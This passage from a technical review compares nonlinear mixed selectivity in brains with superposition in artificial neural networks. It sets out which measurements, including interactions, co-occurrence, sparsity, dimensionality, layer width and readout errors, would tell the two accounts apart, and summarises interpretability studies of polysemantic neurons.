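A stricter test compares the layer's width with the number of dimensions the feature values span. If a linear decoder recovers every feature exactly, the feature values can't span more dimensions than the layer has neurons. The 4,950 pairs, exactly one of which is active on each input, span 4,949 dimensions, so a layer of 1,000 neurons can't represent them all without interference. This test distinguishes real compression from a feature list that is long only because its features are related, but it can't determine which list is the right one.

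That depends on what the rest of the network does. If the next layer reads only the 100 features and ten of the pairs, these 110 features fit easily into 1,000 dimensions, and the other 4,940 pairs are readable only as a by-product of the random connections. Hänni and colleagues make the same point about their random networks, where a probe can detect conjunctions that no later layer uses. They suggest this could explain why a researcher could detect arbitrary XOR combinations of concepts in language models.

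Unused conjunctions are still valuable on the mixed selectivity account because an animal may need them for a new task. On the superposition account, conjunctions are features only if the network represents them for some purpose. A layer would fit both accounts if its later connections read out thousands of conjunctions. If they read out only ten, the same activity would fit only the mixed selectivity account.

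## Which measurements the two accounts predict differently

The layer that detects pairs among 100 features is easy to analyse because its wiring is known. Researchers often don't know which conjunctions the later connections read out in a trained network, and they almost never know this in a brain. They have to rely on measurements such as how neurons respond to combinations of features, how many dimensions the responses span and when a readout fails.

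These measurements can distinguish the two accounts only if each is treated as a claim about why neurons mix features. Under nonlinear mixed selectivity, they do so because a current or future readout needs the combinations, and under superposition, because the layer has too few neurons to give each feature its own. Researchers usually model one claim without considering the other, so only some of the contrasts come from published models, and the rest are inferences.

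### Interaction terms

For two features A and B that are each either present (1) or absent (0), the regression test describes a neuron's response r with four coefficients:

r = b₀ + b₁A + b₂B + b₃AB

The interaction coefficient, b₃, equals the response to both features, minus the response to A alone, minus the response to B alone, plus the response to neither. Taylor and Xu (2024), in *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*, describe it as a difference of differences: the effect of A when B is present minus the effect of A when B is absent. Analysis of variance (ANOVA), a closely related test, checks whether the interaction is larger than trial-to-trial variation alone would produce.

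The mixed selectivity account requires interactions between variables, because without them a population's dimensionality can't exceed the number of variables. The superposition account allows interactions but doesn't require them. This is an inference from the models of storage, in which activity is a weighted sum of feature directions and therefore has no interactions. Testing for interactions can therefore produce evidence against mixed selectivity, if there are none, but not against superposition. Several things other than the needs of a readout can also produce interactions.

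Whether a neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity can depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose a neuron fires at 2 spikes per second when neither feature is present, 4 for A alone, 8 for B alone and 16 for both. Its interaction is 16 − 4 − 8 + 2 = 6, so its mixed selectivity is nonlinear in raw rates. The base-2 logarithms of these rates are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their interaction is 4 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 0. Its mixed selectivity is therefore linear in logarithms, because A always doubles the rate and B always quadruples it. If the rate for both features were 10 instead of 16, the interaction would be 0 in raw rates and about −0.68 in logarithms.

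Some interactions remain after any change of scale that keeps the responses in the same order. For example, in the neuron that responds as 1 − S×C, S has no effect when C is 0 but lowers the response when C is 1. Another example is a neuron that responds more to bananas than to strawberries in one context but less in the other.

The scale also affects what a readout can compute, because the readout sums the signals it receives. If those signals are proportional to firing rate, the readout can use the interaction of 6. Suppose two neurons signal A and B with a strength of 1. A readout gives them weights of 5 and 9, and gives the neuron with rates of 2, 4, 8 and 16 a weight of −1. Its sums for the four conditions are −2, 1, 1 and −2, which solves XOR. But a recording of the neuron alone doesn't show which scale the downstream cells use.

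A threshold can also create an interaction in a neuron that two features share only to save space. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1, and the neuron's response is the amount by which their sum exceeds 0.2. It responds 0 to neither feature, 0.8 to either one alone and 1.8 to both, so it has an interaction of 0.2 even if nothing downstream uses the conjunction. Storage alone doesn't make such thresholds likely, since the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues that only stored features used the linear part of the ReLU where possible. But a layer that also computes something has to use the nonlinear part.

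#### The reservoir baseline

Random wiring produces interactions too. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* compares a randomly wired reservoir of 1,000 units with recordings from monkeys on the same task. The monkeys searched four targets by trial and error for the one that gave a reward, then chose it again on several trials before the rewarded target changed. In simulations without noise, 99.9% of the reservoir's units showed a significant interaction in an ANOVA between the phase (search or repetition) and the target chosen.

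Training adjusted only the connections to the output units, leaving the random connections into and within the reservoir fixed. But the output units fed their choices back into the reservoir, so its activity partly reflected what the network had learned.

In the same test, 28 of 85 neurons (33%) in the monkeys' dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner side of the frontal lobe, showed an interaction. That proportion looks low next to the reservoir's, so these neurons' nonlinear mixed selectivity may not be evidence that the brain has tuned its neurons to combine phase and choice.

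The reservoir's score is so high partly because the test detects whether an interaction exists, regardless of its size. The reservoir's units apply the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that is nearly straight close to zero. A unit that receives A with a weight of 0.3 and B with a weight of 0.2 responds with 0 when neither is present, 0.291 to A, 0.197 to B and 0.462 to both, an interaction of about −0.027. If the response varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 0.1, an experimenter would need about 500 trials per condition for the interaction to be three standard errors from zero. With a standard deviation of 0.01, about five would be enough. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the reservoir's inputs, the share of units that passed fell to 74%.

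The size of an interaction is more informative than its statistical significance. One measure of size is the share of the variance across the four responses that the interaction explains, which is 0.2% for the hyperbolic tangent unit, 0.6% for the neuron with a threshold of 0.2, 8% for the neuron with rates of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and 33% for the neuron that responds as 1 − S×C. With enough trials, a significance test classifies all four units as nonlinear.

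Another useful test is whether some interactions are more common than random wiring would make them. The first reward is the signal to stop searching. Among neurons that responded to feedback, 12% in one monkey and 24% in the other responded most strongly to the first reward. About 1% of all reservoir units did, which was no more than expected by chance after correction for the number of tests. The percentages have different denominators, so the comparison is rough. Still, an excess of one useful combination is better evidence of learned mixing than the total number of interactions. The reservoir did contain the information, since an output unit could be trained to detect the first reward in all 30 simulations.

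#### Why failed generalisation is not a substitute

Researchers sometimes test for nonlinear mixing by training a classifier in one context and testing it in another. Taylor and Xu explain why this can mislead in both directions. Suppose one neuron responds as S + 3C and another as C, so neither has an interaction. A classifier trained to detect S when C is 0 is trained on the points (0, 0) and (1, 0), and puts its boundary where the first neuron's response is 0.5. When C is 1, the points are (3, 1) and (4, 1), and the classifier assigns both to S = 1. It fails because changing C shifts the responses along the direction the classifier uses, even though the mixing is linear.

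A classifier can also generalise despite an interaction between S and C. For example, two neurons might respond as S and a third as 1 − S×C. Training with C = 1 gives weights of 1, 1 and −1 and a threshold of 0.5. With C = 0, the weighted sum is 1 when S is 1 and −1 when S is 0, so the classifier gets both right. A classifier can also fail to generalise when average activity is identical in both contexts, if the second context is noisier.

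Taylor and Xu therefore use a more direct method called pattern difference decoding. They subtract the brain activity evoked by one category of object from that evoked by another, separately for each of two tasks. They then train a classifier to identify which task a difference came from. If the effects of category and task simply add, the differences are the same in both tasks and the classifier can't tell them apart. The method combines small interactions from many places in the brain scan, so it can detect mixing that no single measurement would show. But it tests the same property as the ANOVA, and a positive result doesn't show why the mixing occurs.

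A researcher could also test the two accounts in an artificial network by replacing the activity evoked by features A and B together with the sum that linear mixing would produce, which is the activity for A alone plus the activity for B alone minus the activity for neither. If later layers need the conjunction of A and B, the network should fail on tasks that depend on it but still report A and B correctly. If the neurons share the features only for storage, the network's performance should barely change. As a control, the researcher could change the activity by the same amount in a random direction, since any unusual activity might disrupt later layers. No published model makes this pair of predictions, but both follow directly from the two accounts.

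### Which features share a neuron

As Tye and colleagues argue, a population only has to mix variables that matter to the same task. Neurons that mix variables to support a readout should therefore join those that occur together and that the animal must combine, such as the smell on another mouse's breath and the fruit the animal finds later. Random wiring would join variables whether or not they occur together.

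When there are too few neurons to give each feature its own, superposition instead favours pairing features that rarely occur together. In the neuron that stores two features as h = f₁ − f₂, the ReLU decoder makes a mistake only when both features are present. If this happens on a share q of inputs, the squared error summed over both features averages 2q per input. When each feature is present on 10% of inputs, the error is 0 if they never occur together, 0.02 if they are independent, and 0.1 if each is present half the time the other is.

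The toy models support this for directions. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on sets of correlated features, which were always either all zero or all active, and on sets of anti-correlated features, of which at most one was active at a time. The networks gave correlated features directions at right angles where they could. Anti-correlated features tended to interfere with one another, pointing in opposite directions where possible. When six features formed two correlated sets of three and the network had three dimensions, one common result was an octahedron. Each of its three axes held one feature from each set, pointing in opposite directions, so features that occurred together were at right angles.

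In a larger network with two sets of correlated features, the features within each set were nearly at right angles to each other, even though the network as a whole was in superposition. For inputs that activate only one set, the layer would look as if it had no superposition.

#### When co-occurring features share directions

Networks tend to keep co-occurring features apart only when they are wide enough. Elhage and colleagues find that a narrower network places correlated features close together, so that each strengthens the other. With even less room, the network merges a pair a and b, representing only (a + b)/√2 and discarding the difference between them. In an experiment with three correlated pairs in two dimensions, sparse features formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became less sparse, each pair gradually collapsed into one direction.

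Prieto and colleagues trained networks of different widths on 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle, like the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, a network with a ReLU decoder arranged the features in a circle that reflected the correlations. With six to ten dimensions, it stored them in opposite pairs, and the ReLU removed the interference. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own direction.

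Prieto and colleagues found the same pattern when they compressed lists of 10,000 words from Wikipedia text. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clear clusters. With 800, the clusters were weaker, but they returned when training included weight decay, which penalises large weights. The paper attributes this to the size of the weights. Storing each of the 10,000 words along a separate direction of length 1 gives a total squared weight of about 10,000, while using the correlations to project the words onto 1,000 dimensions gives only 1,000. With the projection, the word "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas", because the two often appear together.

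Superposition predicts that features sharing a neuron will rarely occur together, but only when the layer is too narrow to give each feature its own direction, wide enough to keep correlated features apart, and trained with weak weight decay. A neuron that responds to features that often occur together is compatible with both accounts. A neuron that responds to features that almost never occur together, and that no task combines, is harder to explain as mixed selectivity that serves a readout.

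#### From directions to neurons

These networks have no privileged basis, so applying their results to neurons requires a further inference. Features with overlapping directions don't always share neurons. For example, the two ReLU neurons described earlier store A as (1, 1), B as (1, −1) and C as (−1, 1). B and C point in opposite directions, but no neuron responds to both. One neuron responds to A and B, and the other to A and C, even though A is at right angles to both B and C. A test at the level of neurons therefore has to measure which features activate the same neuron, and can't rely on the overlap between directions.

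The test for rare co-occurrence also needs a way to rule out other reasons why features share a neuron. In the example by Bricken and colleagues, a single neuron fires for two features that never occur together, so it would pass the test without any superposition. Laboratory experiments usually present every combination of variables equally often, so they can show which variables a neuron mixes, but not how often the animal met those combinations before the experiment.

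A cleaner experiment would train networks on pairs of features, independently varying how often the two features occur together and whether the task requires the network to combine them. Every feature would be equally common overall. If neurons share features because the readout needs them combined, the same neurons should respond to both features in the pairs that the task combines, however often those features co-occur. If they share features because neurons are scarce, they should do so for the pairs that rarely co-occur, even if the task never combines them. The predictions differ most clearly for pairs that rarely co-occur and aren't combined, and for pairs that often co-occur and are combined.

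Training the network again from different random starting weights would test whether it mixes features at random. Elhage and colleagues ask whether polysemantic neurons in different models should group the same features, and conclude from their toy models that correlations between features strongly influence the groups. If the same groups reappeared in independently trained networks, that would suggest the data or the task determines them, rather than chance.

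### Feature sparsity and activity density

The published toy models of superposition predict that neurons respond to more features as the features become rarer. Under the mixed selectivity account, the amount of mixing should instead depend on how many combinations of features a readout needs. For example, a readout that has to respond when a smell matches a fruit needs the combination of the two whether fruit is common or rare.

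This makes the usual laboratory task a poor setting for superposition of its own variables. If a variable has two equally likely values, a feature that represents one of them is present on half of the trials, which is above the one-third limit for useful sharing in the one-neuron example. The shared neuron would have a total error of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for a neuron that carries one feature and uses the average value for the other. How rare the features are in the task therefore can't explain why neurons mix two such variables. But an object that appears on every fourth trial may be very rare in the animal's life, and the neurons developed their preferences before the experiment as well as during it.

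A neuron's activity density is easier to measure than the sparsity of the features it responds to, but it is not a substitute. A neuron that responds to 20 independent features, each active on 1% of inputs, is active on about 18% of inputs (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). If each feature is active on 0.1% of inputs, the neuron is active on about 2%. Elhage and colleagues describe superposition as exploiting this gap between feature sparsity and neuron sparsity.

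Nonlinear mixing can produce the same activity density. Tye and colleagues report that about 10–15% of neurons in the amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, respond to a cue that predicts a shock, compared with about 30–40% in the prefrontal cortex. We can't tell from these figures how many features there are per neuron or how rare those features are. On the mixed selectivity account, density matters because it sets the balance between discrimination and generalisation, as Barak and colleagues found. On this account, a layer can also have any density while its inputs stay the same.

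To separate the accounts, a researcher could change how often each feature occurs while keeping the list of features and required combinations fixed. Superposition predicts that neurons will respond to more features as the features become rarer, while mixed selectivity predicts that they will respond to the same required combinations at every frequency. The researcher should compare the neurons' responses rather than the networks' losses. Elhage and colleagues point out that changing how often features occur changes the task, so the losses measure different things.

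The superposition account predicts less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks on each input. If inactive neurons require no computation, a network has less reason to make one neuron serve several rare features. The mixed selectivity account gives no reason for neurons to stop responding to the feature combinations a task requires. This contrast is an inference, and real models only partly meet the condition that inactive neurons require no computation, because a block runs as a whole even when most of its neurons are inactive.

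### Dimensionality across conditions

The published argument for flexible readouts predicts dimensionality well above what linear mixing could produce and close to the maximum. For the monkey task with 24 conditions, linear mixing could produce at most 7 dimensions and the maximum is 23, not counting the extra dimension for the threshold in either figure.

If superposition only stores features, so that h = Wf, then varying V two-valued features while holding everything else fixed can change the activity along at most V dimensions, however many other features the layer stores. Nonlinear mixing allows more, and the gap grows quickly with V. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, varying three features gives at most three dimensions with storage alone and up to seven with nonlinear mixing. Varying ten gives at most ten with storage alone and up to 1,000 with mixing, because the ten features have 1,024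 combinations but the layer has only 1,000 neurons.

Dividing the dimensionality by the layer's width can make even the maximum possible dimensionality look low. Three two-valued features can produce at most seven dimensions, which is 0.7% of the width of a layer of 1,000 neurons. Across millions of texts, a language model layer's activity can fill nearly every dimension because the texts differ in so many ways. Both accounts predict this, so a high value across unrestricted text doesn't help decide between them. A small experiment also can't show that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, because the experiment's few conditions limit the dimensionality whatever else the neurons represent.

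The main confound is that the nonlinear mixing may have happened in an earlier layer. Suppose that layer computes a feature for "French legal text" and a later layer only stores it, alongside "French" and "legal text". The later layer will have an extra dimension for the combination without having mixed anything itself. Texts that combine French and law may also differ in other ways, such as mentioning particular institutions, and those differences would add dimensions too.

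Measuring the dimensionality of responses to the same conditions before and after a layer would help distinguish the two accounts, because a linear map can't increase dimensionality. If the responses span three dimensions before the layer and seven after it, the layer's nonlinearity created the other four. As with interactions, the size of the new dimensions matters, since a slight nonlinearity in each neuron's response can add dimensions too small for a noisy readout to use.

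### The effect of adding neurons

Superposition occurs when there are too few neurons for the features, so adding neurons should eventually let the features stop sharing dimensions. The twelve features that Prieto and colleagues studied had separate directions once there were twelve dimensions. But nonlinear mixing that a task needs should persist. For example, a readout that has to solve XOR needs a neuron that responds to the interaction between the two inputs, however many neurons the layer has.

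Under superposition, widening a layer need not immediately reduce how much features share dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found that when features far outnumber dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features a network learns. The overlap between features stays much the same, because the network uses the added dimensions for features it had previously ignored. Suppose there are 400 useful features and a layer packs two into each dimension. Growing from 30 dimensions to 60 would take it from 60 features to 120, with no less sharing. Only above about 200 dimensions would the layer run out of new features and start to separate the old ones. Nobody knows where that point is for a language model, so polysemantic neurons that persist in a larger model are compatible with superposition.

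Neurons can also stay polysemantic when a network has at least as many neurons as features. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others on such networks, in which random starting weights can make several features strongest on the same neuron, and training with noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity can leave them there. This complicates a remedy from the toy models, in which Elhage and colleagues removed superposition by penalising the hidden layer's total activity, though this raised the loss. A penalty of this kind can make a layer drop features when it has too few neurons, but can keep several features on the same neuron when it has enough.

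Tye and colleagues note that if activity can't be negative, purely selective neurons use less energy than linear mixed ones that give the same geometry. With plenty of neurons, both accounts therefore give reasons for linear mixing to decline, so it doesn't separate them well. They differ in what they predict about nonlinear mixing.

A suitable experiment would fix the list of features and the combinations the task requires, then train networks of increasing width from several random starting points, with and without an activity penalty. The superposition account predicts that unrelated features will stop sharing neurons once the layer is wide enough for all of them, while the mixed selectivity account predicts that interactions for the required combinations will remain at every width. Sharing that remains in wide layers but involves different features after each random start would be accidental.

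Researchers can't run this experiment in brains. Recording from more neurons samples a population more fully but doesn't change its size, so if dimensionality rises with the number of recorded neurons, that doesn't show what would happen if the animal had more neurons. Researchers can compare small and large brain areas, but these also differ in their inputs and functions.

### Readouts and their errors

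The superposition account's most specific predictions about errors come from interference. Suppose a layer of 1,000 neurons stores features along random unit vectors, and a readout detects a feature when the activity's projection onto its vector exceeds ½. If k other features are active at full strength, their interference has a standard deviation of about √(k/1,000). With ten active features this is 0.1, and the readout almost never detects an absent feature. With 100 it is 0.32, and the readout falsely detects about 6% of the absent features.

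Under superposition, errors should also follow the overlaps between features, and they needn't be symmetrical. Elhage and colleagues describe a neuron in a trained network that receives one feature with a weight of 2 and another with a weight of −½, and sends its activity to the corresponding outputs with weights of ½ and 2. At a value of 1, the first feature gives the neuron an activity of 2, which adds 1 to the first output and 4 to the second. At a value of −1, the second feature gives an activity of ½, which adds ¼ to the first output and 1 to the second. Another neuron strongly inhibits the second output whenever the first feature is active, and the output ReLU sets the negative result to zero. This prevents a large false detection, but the network can miss the second feature when both are present, whereas the second feature barely disturbs the first.

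The mixed selectivity account predicts that losing dimensionality makes decisions about combinations of variables fail, while individual variables can still be read out. The correlational evidence from monkeys' errors fits this prediction. The account also predicts that errors depend on how the readout has to group the conditions, so a readout that needs only one variable should be less affected than one that needs XOR.

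The two accounts can be hard to tell apart when an irrelevant feature appears, because both predict more readout errors. On the superposition account, the feature adds interference to every readout whose direction overlaps with its own. On the mixed selectivity account, it can change how neurons respond to the relevant variables, because neurons with strong nonlinear mixing are sensitive to signals outside the task.

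To separate these cases, a researcher could measure how much the irrelevant feature changes activity when it appears alone, then subtract that change from the activity when it appears with the relevant features. If the errors disappear, the interference was additive, and if they remain, the irrelevant feature interacts with the others. In a ReLU layer, some of the remaining errors could come from thresholds, as in the neuron with the interaction of 0.2, so the size of the effect matters again.

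The test should use the network's own weights, because a decoder trained afterwards can succeed where the network fails, or the reverse. Shi and colleagues similarly distinguish between showing that a decoder can recover a feature and showing that changing the feature changes the network's behaviour. If an experiment finds no current use for a combination, that counts against superposition of that combination, but not against the combination's value for future tasks.

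### Where the predictions coincide

When a layer computes conjunctions of sparse features, most of these measurements no longer distinguish the two accounts. In the network that detects pairs among 100 features, the neurons' responses show strong interactions between features and the dimensionality is high, but the readouts work only when few features are active. Adding neurons raises the dimensionality and reduces the interference.

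Even the two predictions about co-occurrence both hold, one if features are single inputs and the other if they are pairs of inputs. A neuron that detects the pair "A and B" combines two inputs that must occur together for it to respond, as mixed selectivity predicts. The same neuron also detects about 190 other pairs, but only one pair is ever active at a time, so the pairs it detects never occur together, as superposition predicts.

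The remaining difference is whether the network uses the conjunctions. To test this, a researcher could replace the activity each pair evokes with the sum that linear mixing would give, one pair at a time, and check whether the output changes. The layer fits both accounts only if thousands of these replacements change the output. The replacements would need the same random controls as before, because pairs share neurons and a change meant for one pair can disturb the readout of another.

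The table gives the predictions where the two accounts differ. "Published" means that an existing model or argument makes the prediction, and "inferred" means that the prediction follows from one.

| Measurement | Mixed selectivity for a readout | Superposition for storage | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction terms | Large and varied (published) | None, or small ones from thresholds (inferred) | Random wiring and the choice of scale also produce interactions |
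| Features that share a neuron | Variables that a task combines (inferred) | Features that rarely occur together (published for directions, inferred for neurons) | Narrow layers and weight decay favour features that co-occur |
| Feature sparsity | Mixing depends on the required combinations (inferred) | More features per neuron as features become rarer (published) | Activity density doesn't reveal feature sparsity |
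| Dimensionality across a few conditions | Up to one less than the number of conditions (published) | At most the number of two-valued features varied (inferred) | An earlier layer may have computed the combinations |
| Adding neurons | Required interactions remain (inferred) | Sharing declines once the layer has room for all useful features (published) | New neurons may first go to new features, and random starting weights can leave accidental sharing |
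| Errors | Combinations fail while single variables stay readable (published) | Errors grow with the number of active features and follow the overlaps (published) | Irrelevant features can cause errors on either account |

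## Evidence from artificial networks

Many measurements that distinguish the two accounts are easier to make in artificial networks than in brains. Researchers can widen a network, retrain it from new starting weights, or silence one neuron and see what changes. Their experiments point to at least three reasons why a neuron responds to unrelated features: the network has too few neurons, it needs to combine the features, or training assigned them to the same neuron by chance. A neuron can also seem to respond to unrelated features only because the analyst has misdescribed it.

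### Compound words and scarce neurons

Some of the clearest evidence that neurons are scarce in real language models comes from the search for neurons that detect compound expressions. A model receives "social security" as two tokens, although the pair means something that neither word means alone. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows about 2.5 billion pairs, far more than any layer has neurons. Even if only a small share of these pairs matter, superposition would help an early layer detect them.

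Gurnee and colleagues looked for such neurons with sparse probing. A sparse probe is a linear classifier that uses the activity of at most k neurons, so lowering k shows how few neurons are enough to detect a feature. They trained probes for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, the largest of which has 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards. For 21 compound expressions, they searched for neurons that respond to the whole expression but not to either word paired with a different word.

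Three neurons in one layer respond to "social security" and are mostly inactive when only one of the words appears. Each also responds to many unrelated phrases, some more strongly than to "social security". But the sum of their activities separates "social security" almost perfectly from all other observed token combinations. Suppose each neuron responds with 1 to "social security" and with 2 to its other phrases, and none of those phrases activates more than one of the three neurons. The sum is then 3 for "social security" and at most 2 for anything else.

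Pairs of tokens suit this scheme because only one pair can end at each position in the text. Features for different pairs are therefore never active together, so they cannot interfere in that way, and the readout only has to distinguish each pair from the others.

#### What the three neurons do and don't show

A feature can need several neurons for reasons other than superposition, for example because it is a union of narrower features. A network might detect athletes with one neuron for footballers, another for hockey players and so on. A probe would then need all of these neurons to detect "athlete", but each athlete would activate only one of them. The three neurons for "social security" are active together on the same phrase, so they are not a union of this kind.

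The feature could also be a conjunction of simpler ones. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "living female soccer player", which a network could represent with one neuron each for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". As with superposition, a probe would do badly with one neuron but well with three. All three neurons would also be active together, so checking for simultaneous activity can't exclude a conjunction. The unrelated phrases make it unlikely that each "social security" neuron has one simple meaning, but the probe alone can't establish this.

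Shi and colleagues add that the study doesn't try to show that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Twenty-one expressions fit easily into a layer with thousands of neurons. The number of possible pairs makes a shortage of neurons plausible, but demonstrating it would require counting the features a decoder can recover.

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. A layer can store 100 features that never occur together in only two dimensions, as evenly spaced directions around a circle. Neighbouring directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.998. For a ReLU neuron to respond with 1 to its own feature and 0 to the neighbours, its input weights must have a length of about 507 and its bias a value of about −506. Large input weights and strongly negative biases should therefore be common where neurons extract features from superposition. Gurnee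 and colleagues found this pattern in roughly the first quarter of the layers, where they expected the model to recognise multi-token expressions.

However, the pattern doesn't distinguish superposition from computing combinations. A neuron that detects "social" followed by "security" needs a negative bias so that neither word alone activates it. Responding only to the two words together is nonlinear mixed selectivity, which the neuron would need even if the layer had room for a separate neuron for every expression.

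#### Neurons with one apparent meaning

The middle layers contained neurons that looked monosemantic. One responded to French text, and another responded to the word "return" in the programming language Go but not in other languages. Gurnee and colleagues had expected such neurons because they reasoned that the language of a text is important enough to have its own neuron. The language of a text is also a poor candidate for superposition, because it stays active over long stretches of text while many other features turn on and off. Important features also had their own neurons in the toy models.

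Silencing the French neuron in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, raised the average loss on French text by 8%. Silencing a French neuron in the largest model, which has about 524,000, raised it by only 0.2%. The larger model evidently depends much less on any one neuron for French, so a neuron that detects a feature well may have little effect on the model's behaviour. The French neuron also responded to French names in English text. Gurnee and colleagues call such neurons monosemantic only provisionally, because ruling out a very rare second feature would require searching billions of tokens.

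Larger models did not simply have fewer polysemantic neurons. As models grew, the number of neurons needed to represent a feature fell on average, but the number needed for compound words hardly changed. Some factual features gained a neuron of their own only in the larger models. Larger models can also split one feature among several neurons, such as separate neurons for capital letters in abbreviations, in program constants and in angry messages. These results fit the expectation that a layer uses added neurons partly to represent new or finer features instead of separating those it already has.

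### Giving features more room

If features share neurons because neurons are scarce, adding neurons should reduce the sharing. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, increased the number of neurons in small networks while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. They split each neuron into two or four sub-neurons and divided its input weights among them, so that no two of them received the same input. Each sub-neuron also needed its own output weights, so they removed the smallest weights elsewhere to compensate, then continued training.

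The main task in Kong and colleagues' study was to decide whether a logical formula is true. The formula consists of clauses of four inputs each, and it is true if all the inputs in at least one clause are active. No two clauses share an input. With eight clauses and eight neurons, the original network classified 78.7% of test cases correctly. Splitting each neuron in two raised this to 99.4% when the inputs of each clause stayed together, and to 88.7% when the inputs were divided at random.

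A random split can help because few sub-neurons receive all the inputs of two clauses. A sub-neuron that receives half the inputs gets all four inputs of a given clause with probability about 1/16, and all eight inputs of two given clauses with probability about 1/256. The split doubles the number of neurons, so the expected number that can mix the two clauses falls to about 1/128 of what it was. Kong and colleagues derive the general form of this result. But with 16 sub-neurons, on average only one receives all the inputs of a given clause, so some clauses will have no such sub-neuron. This is probably one reason the random split did worse than the informed one.

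The improvement was generally largest when the network had few neurons relative to the number of clauses, as the superposition account predicts. Across networks of different widths, it also rose with feature capacity, which measures how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. The improvement levelled off above about 16 clauses for eight neurons, probably because even the split network was too small.

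The first result is nevertheless weaker evidence for scarcity than it looks, because eight neurons are enough for eight clauses. A neuron with a weight of 1 for each of its clause's four inputs and a bias of −3 responds only when all four are active, and eight such neurons solve the task exactly on inputs of 0 and 1. The original network could have implemented this solution, but training didn't find it, so the sharing in this case must come at least partly from training. Only the formulas with more clauses than neurons test whether scarcity makes the sharing worse.

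Kong and colleagues also split networks that classify images, including photographs first converted into features by the vision model CLIP. Splitting improved accuracy on all four datasets. They chose which inputs to keep together by grouping similar columns of the weight table, but this did no better than a random split. They suggest that the grouping probably failed to find the true features. The improvement therefore doesn't show which features the neurons had been mixing, or how many there were.

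Networks generally did worse when their sub-neurons shared inputs than when the inputs were divided among them, even with the same number of sub-neurons and nonzero weights. Adding neurons was therefore not enough by itself. This supports the explanation that dividing the inputs reduces interference, though the networks were small and none was a language model.

#### When better performance misleads

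Lower loss alone doesn't prove that neurons share features. Shi and colleagues describe a 50-neuron network that Braun and others trained to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features. Its loss was lower than that of a network that computes 50 of the features perfectly and ignores the rest, which seemed to show that the trained network computed more functions than it had neurons.

Bhagat and others then showed that the task's features entered along random directions that overlapped slightly, so the target output also included a small linear mixture of the features. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared. They used single training runs and did not fully explain the mechanism, but they showed that the original comparison was unfair. Evidence from the weights and from changing individual features is more reliable, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim provided both for the network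 they trained to minimise the fourth power of the error.

#### Mixture-of-experts models

Shi and colleagues found no direct test of the prediction that mixture-of-experts models have less superposition, but Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson tested it in toy models that store and reconstruct features (*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, 2025). They divided the hidden dimensions among several blocks, called experts, and added a router that learns which experts should process each input.

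In one comparison, every network had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. An ordinary network used all 20 dimensions for every input. The others divided these equally among four, ten, or twenty experts and ran only a quarter or a fifth of the experts at a time. The ordinary network represented the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell as the number of experts rose. The networks with experts tended to represent only about as many features as they had dimensions. Features assigned to different experts couldn't interfere with one another.

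The mixture-of-experts networks had less superposition but reconstructed their inputs less accurately than the ordinary network, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The loss didn't penalize computation, so this experiment can't confirm the reason given for the prediction, which was that networks share dimensions less when inactive neurons need no computation. One possible alternative explanation is that the router sends each expert mostly inputs that contain its features. Those features are then less sparse among the inputs that expert receives, and in the toy models less sparse features share dimensions less.

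The hidden dimensions in these toy models are linear, so the results concern the directions of features, not neurons. Chaudhari and colleagues therefore use "monosemantic" for features with little interference, even if several hidden units represent each one. These results do not measure how many unrelated features a neuron in a large mixture-of-experts language model responds to.

### Sharing neurons by accident

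Random starting weights can leave features sharing a neuron even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. An earlier account of the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism in a small model.

The model stores n features in a layer of m linear neurons, where m is at least n, and reconstructs them with a ReLU at the output. Only one feature is active at a time. Feature i has a list of weights Wᵢ, one per neuron, and training minimises

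L = Σᵢ [(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |Wᵢₖ|]

The first term falls as the network represents feature i more fully, and the second is the interference with other features. The third penalises total activity with strength λ. This penalty makes the neuron axes special, because without it, rotating all the weights would leave the loss unchanged.

When interference is negligible, the first term makes each weight grow, up to a constant factor, at a rate of (1 − |Wᵢ|²) times its size, while the penalty shrinks it at a fixed rate of λ. Weights larger than λ/(1 − |Wᵢ|²) therefore grow and smaller ones shrink. With λ = 0.01, this threshold is 0.1 when |Wᵢ|² is 0.9 and rises to 0.5 when |Wᵢ|² reaches 0.98. As it rises, more weights fall below it until only one remains. The neuron that happened to start with the largest weight for a feature usually ends up representing it alone.

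Two features collide if their largest starting weights are on the same neuron. With m neurons, this happens with probability 1/m. If both weights are positive, each feature makes the output for the other respond, so training shrinks one of the weights and that feature moves to another neuron. If one is positive and the other negative, Wᵢ·Wⱼ is negative and the output ReLU sets it to zero, so the collision adds no loss and both features stay on the neuron.

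There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and half of their collisions are harmless in this way, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about n²/4m. Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed fairly well with this formula, which gives:

| Neurons (m) | Polysemantic neurons expected for 256 features | Share of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 25% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1.6% |
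| 4,096 | 4 | 0.1% |

The formula gives fewer than one polysemantic neuron only when there are more than 16,384 neurons, or 64 per feature. Having at least one neuron per feature therefore doesn't guarantee that each neuron will represent only one feature.

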